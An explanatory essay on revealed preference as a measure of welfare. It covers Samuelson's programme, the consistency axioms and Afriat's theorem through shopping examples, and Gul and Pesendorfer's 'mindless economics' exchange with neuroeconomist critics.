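# Revealed preference as a measure of welfare: the case for "mindless economics" and its critics

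## How economists came to measure welfare by choice

A revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers when a person chooses one available option over another. The idea grew out of the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on what people buy at given prices. Many economists have since also treated a person's choices as the measure of how well off that person is. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have defended this practice under the name "mindless economics", while critics such as Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman have argued that choices are not an adequate measure of welfare.

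### Preference, utility, welfare

Suppose Ruth has four pounds for lunch at a station kiosk, where a pasty and a tub of fruit salad each cost four pounds. She buys the pasty.

When economists say that Ruth has a *preference*, they mean that she ranks one option above another. They usually assume that she can compare any two options and that her ranking is transitive, so if she ranks pasties above salad and salad above soup, she ranks pasties above soup. A *utility* function u represents this ranking by giving each option a number, such that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when she ranks x above y. In present-day usage, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 2 for the pasty and 1 for the salad describe Ruth's ranking as well as scores of 900 and 3.

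*Welfare* is how well things go for a person. A *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If Ruth swaps her pasty for a colleague's sandwich and both are better off, the swap is a Pareto improvement as long as nobody else is worse off. This definition doesn't specify what "better off" means. Economists usually assume that Ruth is better off when she gets something she prefers. That is a substantive assumption, and it took some decades to become standard.

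### From pleasure to ranking

The British economists who first built a mathematical theory of the consumer, including William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and Francis Edgeworth in 1881, treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands 2007) sets out the standard account of this period and then criticizes it. If one basket of goods gave a consumer 20 units of utility and another gave 25, the difference of 5 was supposed to be a real amount of pleasure. Edgeworth wished for a "hedonimeter", an instrument to measure it. If different people's units are comparable, a government can also add them up and choose the policy with the largest total.

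On this view, people bought what they expected to please them. Anyone who thought that a good life is a pleasant one could count the pleasure itself as the benefit, and so needed no separate argument to get from utility to welfare.

The only evidence about the quantity came from introspection, each person's inspection of his or her own mind, and by the early twentieth century scientists had largely stopped counting introspection as observation. Hands points out that this was a change in what people counted as empirical more than a conversion to empiricism. John Stuart Mill had been a thorough empiricist and still defended introspection in economics.

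Pareto, then Eugene Slutsky in 1915 and John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in 1934, found that the theory of demand needs only the order in which a consumer ranks the options, not how much utility the consumer gets from each. If a function u represents a consumer's ranking, then so does any function that rescales u without changing the order, and all of them lead to the same purchases from the same budget. Economists call a utility scale *cardinal* if the sizes of the gaps between its values have meaning, and *ordinal* if it gives only the order.

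The move to an ordinal scale brought a considerable loss. On such a scale, the old law that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before is neither true nor false. If having no pasties scores 0, one scores 10 and two score 15, the second pasty adds 5 where the first added 10. Rescaling to 0, 10 and 40 leaves the order and the purchases unchanged, but the second pasty now adds three times as much as the first.

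Economists also gave up adding utility across people. Lionel Robbins, whose essay on the nature of economics appeared in 1932, argued that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions, because no one can look into another person's mind to measure them. A welfare economist who accepted this could no longer say that a tax on the rich raised total utility, but could still identify a Pareto improvement, which requires only each person's own ranking. This helps explain how economists came to use a single ranking both to predict what Ruth buys and to record what is good for her.

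That ranking was still mental, however. Robbins thought that people know from everyday inner experience that they can rank their wants, and he dismissed behaviourism, the school of psychology that admitted only outward behaviour, as a "queer cult". Hands takes this as one of several signs that the story of economists abandoning psychology is too simple. Jevons, supposedly a committed hedonist, had treated pleasures and pains as something like mechanical forces, and Slutsky wanted to reconnect utility with psychology after separating them.

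### Samuelson's changing aim

Samuelson, a Junior Fellow at Harvard, thought the reformers had not gone far enough. In the opening of his 1938 paper, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, he argued that they had given up measurable pleasure because nobody can observe it, yet still assumed a particular shape for indifference curves, the lines that join bundles of goods a person ranks equally. Roughly, they assumed that the more bread people have, the less of other things they will give up for another loaf. They could no longer appeal to introspection to justify this. If they justified it by saying that it leads to plausible demand in the market, the argument was circular, since demand was what they were trying to explain. Samuelson concluded that even the best modern work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

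Wong (2006) recalls in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson was not the first to try to separate demand theory from psychology. In 1892 Irving Fisher had proposed the bare postulate that each individual acts as he desires, which a later critic said amounts to saying that each individual acts as he acts. Gustav Cassel wanted economists to assume demand functions and nothing behind them. Samuelson complained that Cassel never worked out what he was assuming about the world by doing so.

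Samuelson started from the quantities a consumer buys at given prices and income, and required her choices to be consistent. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she does not buy the other on a different occasion when she could have afforded the first. From this he derived almost every restriction that ordinal utility theory places on demand. The exception was a symmetry condition, which says that if a buyer is compensated for the change in her purchasing power, a small rise in the price of tea shifts her demand for coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee shifts her demand for tea. Without that condition, an economist cannot in general work back from demand to a utility function. Samuelson did not much mind this in 1938, because he did not want to recover one. According to Hands, his paper does not use the phrase "revealed preference" because he wanted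 a theory without preferences.

Ten years later, Samuelson's aim had changed. His 1948 paper, which made the phrase "revealed preference" common, used a consumer's purchases to construct that consumer's indifference curves. Hendrik Houthakker then strengthened the consistency requirement so that it also implied the missing symmetry, and in 1950 Samuelson announced that the programme was complete. He now described its goal as finding everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand. By 1953 he held that convenience was in principle the only reason to choose between revealed preference and ordinal utility theory.

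Stanley Wong's book, first published in 1978, is the fullest attack on this history. Wong finds three different problems in Samuelson's work: to derive the results of utility theory without utility (1938), to construct an indifference map from market behaviour (1948), and to state the observable equivalent of utility theory (1950). Constructing a person's indifference map assumes that the person has one, so Wong asks whether, if the 1948 project is sound, the original objection to utility was simply a mistake. The 1950 result is also hard to reconcile with the 1938 aim, because it treats the new theory as equivalent to the one it was meant to replace. Wong adds that two theories can hardly be logically equivalent if only one of them deals in observables. He also argues that Samuelson solved none of the three problems, and that later, more rigorous versions by other economists have the same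 fault because it lies in how the problems were conceived.

Historians disagree about whether Samuelson changed his mind. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that after some early wavering he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, so it is misleading to picture him as a young behaviourist who later recanted. A passage that Wong himself quotes supports this. In another paper of 1938, Samuelson described his proposal as a new set of postulates from which one could recover all the elements of the earlier analysis, which suggests that he did not mean to discard the old theory. Samuelson's own recollection supports both readings. Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, reprints his account of how a remark in Gottfried Haberler's seminar in 1936 led him to see that he could dispense with "almost all notions of utility" and still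 derive whatever was valid in utility analysis. But he wrote that in 1950, when recovering utility had become the declared goal, and Backhouse warns that Samuelson's memories tended to conform to his later view of himself.

Wong seems right on the main point that doing without preferences is a different project from measuring them, regardless of who pursued which and when. He seems too quick on a lesser point, his puzzle about equivalence, which has an answer. Two theories can have exactly the same consequences for purchases even if one of them also posits a ranking in the buyer's head. Houthakker's proof established that the consequences are the same, and Samuelson overstated it when he inferred that nothing in principle separates the theories.

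The versions differ greatly in what they offer for measuring welfare. A theory that recovers each consumer's complete ranking gives economists something they could read as a scale of better and worse for the consumer, which a theory without preferences does not.

### Three claims under one name

In *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, Hands (2014) describes revealed preference as a broad programme containing several distinct theories. The phrase also covers three claims of quite different kinds, and people who accept one often believe they have accepted the others too.

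The *method claim* is that economists should test their theories against what people choose, not against survey answers, brain activity or any other evidence. The *meaning claim* is that a preference is a pattern in choice. To say that Ruth prefers the pasty to the salad is to say only that she picks it, or would pick it, when both are on offer. The *value claim*, or choice standard of welfare, is that the pasty is better for Ruth than the salad if and only if she would choose it over the salad.

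Ruth's lunch shows that these claims are separate. An analyst at the kiosk's head office tests her theories of demand on till records alone, because they are plentiful and because people misreport what they eat. She accepts the method claim, but she thinks a preference is a judgement in Ruth's head and the till record is only evidence of it. She also suspects that the pasty is bad for Ruth's blood pressure.

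A psychologist could accept the meaning claim, using "Ruth prefers pasties" only as a name for Ruth's tendency to pick them, but reject the method claim and test his theories of that tendency with questionnaires and response times. He could also have no view on whether the tendency is good for Ruth, since a pattern of behaviour does not by itself show that the behaviour is beneficial. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson remarked that a physicist may usefully describe a ball rolling down a slope "as if" it minimised some quantity, and that nobody is tempted to credit a falling apple with choice or deliberation. Describing an object's motion this way also does not imply that the object benefits from it.

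Ruth's brother, finally, holds the value claim. He believes that adults are the authorities on their own lunches and that whatever Ruth would choose is better for her. He also thinks that a preference is a state of mind that leads to a choice. When he wants to know what she would pick from an unfamiliar menu, he asks her, and he takes it for granted that her answer is evidence, both for him and for an economist.

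Writers on revealed preference do not always separate claims about method from claims about welfare. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands quotes the advanced textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green for the current view. The textbook recommends the choice-based approach because its assumptions concern things one can observe directly. That reason is methodological and has no bearing on whether anyone is better off. Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, describes the aim of his 1938 work as telling from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left him or her better off. This description has some basis, since Backhouse traces the idea to Haberler's work on index numbers, which economists use to compare living standards when prices change. But the 1938 paper opens with a complaint about explaining demand, and one can accept that complaint without holding any view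 about welfare.

The value claim has a separate origin. Hands suggests that economists never gave up the idea of a freely choosing consumer, even at the height of behaviourism, partly because of consumer sovereignty. This is the idea that people in a market freely choose the goods they most prefer, and that this makes markets morally different from other ways of running an economy. Someone drawn to this idea may want to treat choices as authoritative whichever theory of demand is right.

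Yet in practice much of the support for the value claim comes from the other two. Many economists already accepted that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. If preferring is choosing, as the meaning claim holds, the choice standard follows. This inference is valid only if "prefer" has the same sense in both steps, and the idea that it is good for Ruth to get what she prefers sounds most plausible when her preference is a considered judgement, less so when it is only a regularity in what she picks up at a kiosk. The method claim protects the choice standard from refutation, because if choices are the only admissible evidence, nobody can produce evidence that Ruth chose something worse for her. But that protection is no reason to believe the standard. The two sides' dispute about welfare is over the value claim and how much support the other two claims can legitimately give it.

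## The axioms and what they let an observer infer

An observer who knows only what someone bought and at what prices can sometimes work out whether a price change left that person better or worse off. Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and milk £1 a pint, and Ruth buys five loaves and five pints a week for £10. A year later bread costs £2, milk still costs £1, and she buys three loaves and six pints for £12. We can write these bundles as (5, 5) and (3, 6), with loaves first.

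Ruth is spending more, but prices have also gone up, so her total spending doesn't show whether she is better off. The observer has to work out what each bundle would have cost at the other year's prices. In the first year, (3, 6) would have cost £9. Ruth could have bought it and had £1 left, but she chose (5, 5). In the second year, (5, 5) would have cost £15, which is £3 more than she spent. If she ranks bundles the same way in both years, she has moved to a bundle that she ranks lower. The observer can then conclude, without using a utility function, that she is worse off by the choice standard of welfare.

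The inference rests on the £9. The £15 shows only that her second purchase does not contradict her first, since (5, 5) was now beyond her budget. The two figures also roughly limit the size of her loss. Ruth could have bought her current basket for £9 at the old prices, so the change has hurt her at least as much as losing £1 of her old £10 would have. An extra £3 a week would let her buy (5, 5) again at the new prices, so £3 is enough to compensate her.

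Often an observer cannot tell from the receipts which bundle Ruth prefers. If she had spent £13 on two loaves and nine pints in the second year, she could not have afforded either bundle when she bought the other. The two loaves and nine pints would have cost £11 in the first year, and (5, 5) would have cost £15 in the second. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, point out that when the data reveal no preference between two bundles, even indirectly through other purchases, the data fit both a ranking that puts the first bundle above the second and one that puts it below.

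### Contradictions between purchases

The inference about Ruth assumed that her choices are consistent, and the axioms of revealed preference state what consistency requires. The simplest, which Samuelson started from in 1938, is now called the *weak axiom* or WARP. It requires that a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. To apply it to shopping, let p₁ be the prices in the first period and x₁ the bundle she bought then, so that p₁·x₂ is what the second bundle would have cost at those prices. If x₁ and x₂ are different bundles and p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, the weak axiom requires that p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂. Ruth's choices satisfy the axiom, because p₁·x₂ = 9 is less than p₁·x₁ = 10, and p₂·x₁ = 15 is more than p₂·x₂ = 12.

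The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, so it can miss a contradiction among three. Suppose Ruth spends £5 a week on bread, milk and eggs for three weeks, as follows.

| Week | Prices (bread, milk, eggs) | Ruth buys | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2, £1, £2 | A = (2, 1, 0) | £5 | £4 | £6 |
| 2 | £2, £2, £1 | B = (0, 2, 1) | £6 | £5 | £4 |
| 3 | £1, £2, £2 | C = (1, 0, 2) | £4 | £6 | £5 |

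Her choices in any two weeks are consistent with each other. For instance, she bought A when she could have afforded B, but she could not afford A when she bought B. Yet she chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no transitive ranking is consistent with all three choices.

Houthakker's *strong axiom* of 1950 excludes such circles. The notation x S y means that she bought x when she could have afforded a different bundle y. The weak axiom forbids x S y together with y S x, and the strong axiom forbids every chain x S y S z … S x, however long. With only two goods, the weak axiom already rules out longer circles, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in their survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. With three or more goods, it does not. Isaac (2008), in lecture notes, credits David Gale with showing this in 1960 by constructing a whole system of demand that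 satisfies the weak axiom but violates the strong one.

Both axioms can count indifference as inconsistency. If Ruth buys a pasty on Monday and a fruit salad on Tuesday, each for £4 and each with the other on sale, she has broken the weak axiom, though she may simply like them equally. The *generalized axiom*, or GARP, allows for this. Ruth reveals a preference for x over y if she buys x when y costs no more, and a strict preference if y costs less. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, she cannot also reveal a strict preference for y over x. Her two lunches satisfy GARP because neither was cheaper than the other.

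The difference in cost matters because economists assume that near any bundle there is always another that Ruth would like better, a condition they call *local non-satiation*. If y was strictly cheaper than x, she could have afforded a bundle near y that she liked better than y. She bought x instead, so she ranks x strictly above y. Without some such condition, no purchase could count against the theory, since a person who was indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

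### Afriat's theorem

A person who maximizes a strictly increasing utility function must satisfy GARP. In a chain of R's, each bundle has at least as much utility as the next, so the first has at least as much as the last. If the last bundle also stood in relation P to the first, the first bundle's utility would have to be greater than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse. If a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function gives each purchase at least as much utility as anything else the person could have afforded at the time. (A function is concave if its value at a mixture of two bundles is always at least the corresponding mixture of its values at the two bundles.) GARP is therefore all that the theory of utility maximization implies about such a list.

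The proof builds the function from the receipts. Give each purchase xₜ a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for the value of an extra pound to the buyer at that point. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

The utility of any other purchase can exceed that of purchase t by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost.

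Dziewulski and colleagues find the numbers by starting with the highest-ranked bundles and working down. For Ruth's first two receipts, we can give (5, 5) a level of 13 and let a pound in the first year be worth 1. Since (3, 6) would have cost a pound less that year, its level can be at most 12. If we set it at 12, a pound in the second year must be worth at least a third, because (5, 5) cost £3 more than (3, 6) at that year's prices, and 12 plus three times the value of a pound must reach at least 13. We can use a value of 1. A suitable value can always be found in longer lists too, because a higher-ranked bundle must have cost more at the prices at which the person bought the lower-ranked one. Otherwise, that purchase would have revealed the lower-ranked bundle to be at least as good. For bundles of equal rank, GARP guarantees that none of them was cheaper than the one the person bought.

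Each receipt now gives a ceiling on the utility of any bundle whatever, and the utility function takes the lowest ceiling. For b loaves and m pints, Ruth's is

U(b, m) = the smaller of b + m + 3 and 2b + m.

The utility function gives 13 to (5, 5), her purchase in the first year, and 12 to (3, 6), her purchase in the second. In the first year she could afford only bundles with b + m of at most 10, and none of these scores more than 13. In the second year she could afford only bundles with 2b + m of at most 12, and none of these scores more than 12. Each purchase therefore scored at least as high as any other bundle she could afford that year.

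Because the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. Researchers still rely on this check. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) applies the theorem to choice data from laboratory experiments and supermarket scanners, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses it to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour.

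The theorem guarantees that some function fits, and usually many do. The smaller of 5b + 5m − 21 and 4b + 2m also fits both of Ruth's receipts, giving 29 to (5, 5) and 24 to (3, 6). The earlier function ranks two loaves and ten pints above (5, 5), by 14 to 13, but this one ranks that bundle below (5, 5), by 28 to 29. Ruth could not afford the bundle in either year, and we cannot tell from her receipts which ranking is right. A list of purchases at fixed prices also cannot reveal a taste for extremes, such as liking a week of all bread or all milk better than a mixture. If any function with local non-satiation fits the list, so does a concave one, which represents no such taste.

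Passing the test can also mean very little. Isaac notes that the test cannot detect violations when budget lines do not cross, for instance when a person's spending grows much faster than prices change. If Ruth's income doubled every year while prices barely moved, she could always afford last year's bundle but could never have afforded this year's bundle earlier, so she would satisfy GARP whatever she bought.

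### How bad is a contradiction?

Tom buys four loaves and two pints of milk when bread costs £2 a loaf and milk £1 a pint. The next week the prices are swapped, and he buys two loaves and four pints. He spends £10 each week, when the other week's bundle would have cost £8. His first purchase reveals a strict preference for the first bundle over the second, and his second purchase reveals the reverse. His choices therefore violate both the weak axiom and GARP, and no strictly increasing utility function can fit them.

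Consumers sometimes break GARP only because goods such as loaves come in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit of the first good when it costs £3 and the second costs £2, and one unit of the second when the prices are reversed. She breaks GARP, but she may value the two goods equally and have no use for the pound she would save by buying the cheaper one, since it could not buy anything. The apparent contradiction could not arise if she could spend that pound on another good that comes in any quantity. Whole units do not explain Tom's choices. In the first week, his £10 would have bought two loaves and six pints, which is more than he chose in the second week. In the second week, it would have bought six loaves and two pints, which is more than he chose in the first.

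A set of purchases either passes or fails GARP, so in 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how far a failing set falls short. For a number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most e times as much as x when the person bought x. The preference counts as strict only if y cost less than that. When e is 1, these are the ordinary definitions, and as e falls, fewer comparisons count. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

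If e is 0.9, Tom's £10 purchase counts as at least as good as any bundle that cost up to £9, and strictly better than any that cost less than £9. The alternative cost £8 in both weeks, so the contradiction stands. At 0.8 the limit is exactly £8, so each bundle counts as at least as good as the other but neither counts as strictly better, and the contradiction disappears. Any higher e brings it back, so Tom's index is 0.8. At that level, a strictly increasing utility function exists that ranks each of his purchases at least as high as anything that cost up to £8 that week. It gives the two bundles equal utility, so each week he paid £10 for something he could have matched for £8. Economists therefore read an index of 0.8 as a waste of up to a fifth of the budget.

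An index of this kind separates costly contradictions from trivial ones, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990) argues more generally that economists should ask whether a departure from optimizing is economically large, not only whether it is statistically significant. But this kind of index does not identify the cause of a contradiction. Tom's index would be 0.8 whether he wasted money, could not reliably tell the two bundles apart, or changed his tastes during the week. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a formal model for the second interpretation. If his tastes changed, both purchases could have been right for him, and he wasted nothing.

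That last possibility affects consistent records too, because the axioms apply to a single, unchanging ranking. In his teaching notes *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (2012), Border imagines a man who has a burrito for lunch on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. These could be three choices from one menu, or a single choice of a varied week. In the extreme case, a person chooses one detailed plan for a whole life, and an observer can infer almost nothing from that single observation.

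### Choices from menus

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that the weak axiom is much stronger when it covers choices from every finite menu and not just from budgets. If a person picks one option from each menu, her choices satisfy the axiom exactly when she always picks the highest available option in a single complete and transitive ranking, so the strong axiom is unnecessary in this setting.

Suppose the kiosk offers Ruth two things at a time, and she takes the pasty over the salad and the salad over the soup. If it then offers all three, the axiom rules out the salad, because she took the pasty when both were available. It also rules out the soup, because she took the salad over it. So she takes the pasty, and since she took it with soup on offer, she must also take it when only pasty and soup remain. Her choices between pairs are therefore transitive. The axiom also requires that whatever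 she takes from a larger menu, she also takes when it is paired with any other item on that menu.

The argument depends on the menu of three. Border gives the case of someone who picks x from x and y, y from y and z, and z from x and z. If these are the only menus, the choices satisfy the weak axiom, since no two menus share more than one option, but they still go in a circle. Ruth's three weeks of shopping also went in a circle without violating the weak axiom, because there was no week in which she could afford all of A, B and C.

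Amartya Sen later proved that WARP needs to hold only on menus of two and three options. With ten options, that means 165 of the 1,013 menus that contain at least two. This is still far more than anyone observes outside a laboratory, and Sen asked whether economists were entitled to the assumption. According to Isaac, the answer depends on what the axiom is for. If it is a requirement of rationality, there is no reason for it to apply to budgets but not to other menus. If it is a hypothesis about behaviour, a limited scope is easier to defend, but the natural limit then seems to be the choices that someone has actually observed.

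A simpler condition does the same job when the person picks a single option each time. *Contraction consistency* requires that an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. If Ruth takes the pasty from pasty, salad and soup, she still takes it when the soup has sold out. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and on finite menus it is equivalent to WARP for such choices. They also suggest a way to read it that makes no mention of the mind. Suppose Ruth takes the pasty from all three but the salad once the soup is gone. Then her lunch depends on whether the server offers everything at once or first asks if she wants soup and only then offers the other two. Someone who satisfies the condition ends up with the same lunch either way. (Sen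 has argued that people sometimes have good reasons to break it.)

Contraction consistency is no longer enough when several options can be acceptable. Suppose Ruth would accept either the pasty or the salad when only those two are available, but accepts only the pasty when there is also soup. She satisfies contraction consistency because the pasty is acceptable on both menus. But she breaks the version of the weak axiom that allows multiple choices, because the salad is as acceptable as the pasty on the first menu but not on the second. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, recall Sen's result for this case. A relation of "at least as good as" can explain the choices only if they satisfy both contraction consistency and an *expansion* condition, which requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined.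 WARP also ensures that the relation is transitive, which these two conditions do not.

### From "chosen" to "better off"

Even if an observer watched Ruth choose from every menu and recovered her whole ranking, the ranking would not show how strongly she prefers one thing to another. The two utility functions that fit her receipts put (5, 5) ahead of (3, 6) by 1 and by 5, but the size of the gap has no meaning on an ordinal scale. The limits of £1 and £3 on the harm from more expensive bread are sums of money at particular prices, and they do not measure how much a pound matters to her.

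The axioms also don't let an observer make the comparisons of welfare between people that economists gave up after Robbins. An observer can't tell from Ruth's and Tom's rankings whether her gain from a subsidy is larger than his loss from the tax that pays for it.

Rubinstein and Salant argue that even claims about Pareto improvements can go beyond what choices reveal. Suppose Ruth and a colleague are to meet at one of two cafés and cannot call each other. Both would rather meet at the first than at the second, and both would rather meet at either than miss each other. If each expects the other at the second café, both go there. Ruth's choice reveals that she prefers meeting at the second café to waiting alone at the first. It does not reveal that she would rather they both went to the first, because she never decides for both of them. But an observer would have to know this preference to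 claim that both would be better off there. A defender of the choice standard can reply that it concerns what Ruth *would* choose if she could decide for both of them. The reply seems fair, but it relies on a choice that nobody in this situation makes.

The connection between the ranking and Ruth's good is the hardest thing to get from the axioms. Border describes someone so afraid of odd numbers that he prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. His choices are rational in the technical sense because they follow a ranking. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person whose happiness we could measure and who consistently chooses whatever gives her the least of it, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. Reversing a complete and transitive ranking gives another complete and transitive ranking, so she satisfies every condition that a happiness maximizer would, and no test of consistency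 on menus could distinguish the two.

Rubinstein and Salant also set out what the standard approach has to assume to avoid this result. First, the person correctly identifies her options. Second, her choices maximize some ranking, which they call her *behavioural preferences*. Third, these are identical to her *mental preferences*, her own attitudes to the options, which they take to reflect her well-being. The third assumption lets an observer infer that she is better off with what she chose, but only if her attitudes do reflect her well-being. Checking her choices against the axioms tests the second assumption but not the third.

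In their example of how the first assumption can fail, a man choosing between two candidates takes the top file from an alphabetical stack without reading either file. An observer would wrongly conclude that he thought the first candidate better. If he did this with every stack, his choices would always satisfy the weak axiom and contraction consistency, because alphabetical order is complete and transitive. His consistency is evidence that he follows a stable rule, which in this case is alphabetical order.

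Someone who accepts the meaning claim has no separate mental ranking to infer, but still has to assume the choice standard of welfare. Border thinks that people feel preferences and that choices are the way to find out about them, but he allows that giving people what they want may not make them better off. He cites Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who distinguish wanting something from liking it. The assumption looks fairly safe for bread and milk, because Ruth has had both for years and sees every week how her choices turn out. It is harder to rely on when people choose only once, as with a pension.

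## Gul and Pesendorfer's case for choice as the only standard

Smokers buy cigarettes every week and see how the purchase turns out, just as people do with bread and milk, yet many smokers say they wish they could stop. In 2001 the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi used a model of addiction to argue that these smokers' purchases do not show what is good for them. The smokers in their model are *time-inconsistent*, meaning they settle the same trade-off differently depending on when they face it.

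Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, describe the usual experiment on preference reversal. Suppose Tom can have either £10 on Friday or £15 a week later. If he has to decide on Monday, he chooses the £15. If he decides on Friday, when he can have the £10 immediately, he takes the £10. Both choices fit a simple model in which Tom values anything he will get after today at half its amount. On Monday he compares £5 with £7.50, and on Friday he compares £10 with £7.50.

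An economist who wants to know what is good for Tom now has two conflicting choices of Tom's to go on. Gruber and Kőszegi sided with the earlier point of view, as economists who use such models usually do. They concluded that a benevolent government would want to intervene against smoking even if smokers harmed nobody else.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec made a broader challenge. They wanted economists to learn from neuroscience how people decide, because standard models describe careful deliberation and people often choose without much of it. The slides for *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a talk Gul wrote with Pesendorfer, reduce the challenge to two claims: that evidence from psychology and physiology refutes standard economic models, and that economists cannot base a measure of welfare on behaviour, because behaviour and welfare are different things. The slides also class Gruber and Kőszegi's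 work as "neuroeconomics", though their argument did not rely on brain data.

Gul and Pesendorfer answered both claims in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). In 2007 they published a six-page paper on welfare, *Welfare without Happiness*. The earlier essay came out in 2008 as the opening chapter of a collection, and several other chapters reply to it.

### Why brain data cannot refute a model of choice

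Suppose Ruth can toss a coin for £100 or nothing, and takes a certain £45 instead. An economist calls her *risk-averse*, because she accepts less than the toss's average payoff of £50, and represents her choices with a concave utility function. Camerer and his co-authors wrote that much risk-averse behaviour comes from immediate fear, which seems largely traceable to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. In his slides, Pesendorfer compares the two descriptions and says that which is truer depends on the discipline. To an economist, risk aversion is a pattern in choices between gambles, so the concave function would still describe Ruth's choice if a scanner found no unusual activity in her amygdala when she turned down the toss.

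Gul and Pesendorfer argue that standard economic models assume and imply nothing about the physiology of the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them. According to the slides, neuroeconomists mistake a model of choice for a model of the brain and wrongly expect brain science to supply the numbers in a utility function. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that an economist can learn how risk-averse Ruth is only from her choices.

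Bryan Caplan, who discussed the essay for Econlib (2006), thought this was its best part. He wrote that if someone claimed a study of the common cat disproved a theorem about prime numbers, we could dismiss the claim out of hand. But he also thought Gul and Pesendorfer pushed the separation too far, almost as if it held by definition. The comparison with prime numbers makes their case look stronger than it is. No fact about the world bears on a theorem, but an economic model is supposed to predict what people do, which depends partly on their brains. A discovery about Ruth's brain cannot show that she took the coin toss, but it could give an economist reason to doubt that she will turn down the next one.

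Gul and Pesendorfer argue that "in standard economics, the testable implications of a theory are its content". Suppose brain scans or interviews suggest a new theory. On this view, economists can test the theory on choices if it predicts different ones from the old theory, and otherwise it adds nothing. Either way, the scans or interviews were useful only as inspiration, and economists can ignore them once they know what the theory implies.

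The slides apply this test to a theory that Kőszegi developed with Matthew Rabin, in which people judge options against a reference point. Someone who has come to think of a mug as hers, for example, feels its loss when she gives it up. The reference point is whatever she ends up choosing, so she might choose the mug if nothing else on offer looks better once she thinks of it as hers. According to a proposition in the slides, choices from any finite set of options fit the theory exactly when some complete ranking of pairs explains them, even if that ranking is not transitive. She might rank the mug above a pen and the pen above a notebook, but treat the mug and the notebook as equally good. The theory's implications for choice therefore differ from those of the standard theory only because it drops the transitivity axiom.

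According to the slides, Kőszegi and Rabin would object that this is irrelevant because they were writing about a real feeling, not transitivity. But by Gul and Pesendorfer's test, a feeling that makes no further difference to choice is not part of the theory's economic content.

The economist Noah Smith doubts the test itself. On his blog, in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), he takes the finding that stock-market returns are slightly predictable over the long run. Some economists think investors' willingness to bear risk changes over time, and others think investors form irrational expectations. Prices alone cannot decide between them, because a price reflects both at once. But if investors' answers to surveys turned out to predict later prices, anyone could use the surveys to make money. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the success of those bets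 would itself show up in prices, which are choice data. That seems right about the final test. It doesn't show that economists should ignore the surveys before the prices come in, when two theories fit every choice so far and differ about the next. (Camerer has defended non-choice evidence at length, and Schipper argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already relies on it.)

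### Welfare as a definition

Someone could accept all of this and still think that Ruth's choices are a poor guide to her welfare. Gul and Pesendorfer make a different argument about welfare. Pesendorfer states in his slides that the economist's notion of welfare "is a definition, not a theory". If "Ruth is better off with the pasty" means that she would choose the pasty, no experiment can show that she chose it and was worse off, just as no measurement can show that a metre is not a hundred centimetres. Critics can replace the definition, but they cannot disprove it. Pesendorfer adds that neuroeconomists have no alternative definition.

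This turns the value claim, or choice standard, into a convention about words. Gul and Pesendorfer had already written in 2002 that in standard models a person's welfare is synonymous with that person's choices. Their reason was that there is no objective standard of self-interest, so it is unclear what it would mean for people to knowingly act against their own interests. Psychologists often regard it as obvious that people sometimes do this.

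Gul and Pesendorfer use cigarette taxes to illustrate what this definition implies in practice. Under the choice standard, a model that implies smokers would be better off with a higher tax also implies that they would choose it, so if they vote against it, that is evidence that the model is wrong. Gruber and Kőszegi, by contrast, can find that a tax benefits smokers without expecting any smoker to choose it, which in Gul and Pesendorfer's view "severs the link between choice and welfare".

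An advantage of the choice standard is that an economist who uses it can make a claim about smokers' welfare that smokers themselves can refute. But a vote on the tax is an imperfect test, because a smoker voting on a tax that starts tomorrow may be thinking about tomorrow's cigarettes. His vote on a tax that starts next year would be better evidence of what he wants for himself when no cigarette is at stake. The votes of people who don't smoke would provide no evidence of this.

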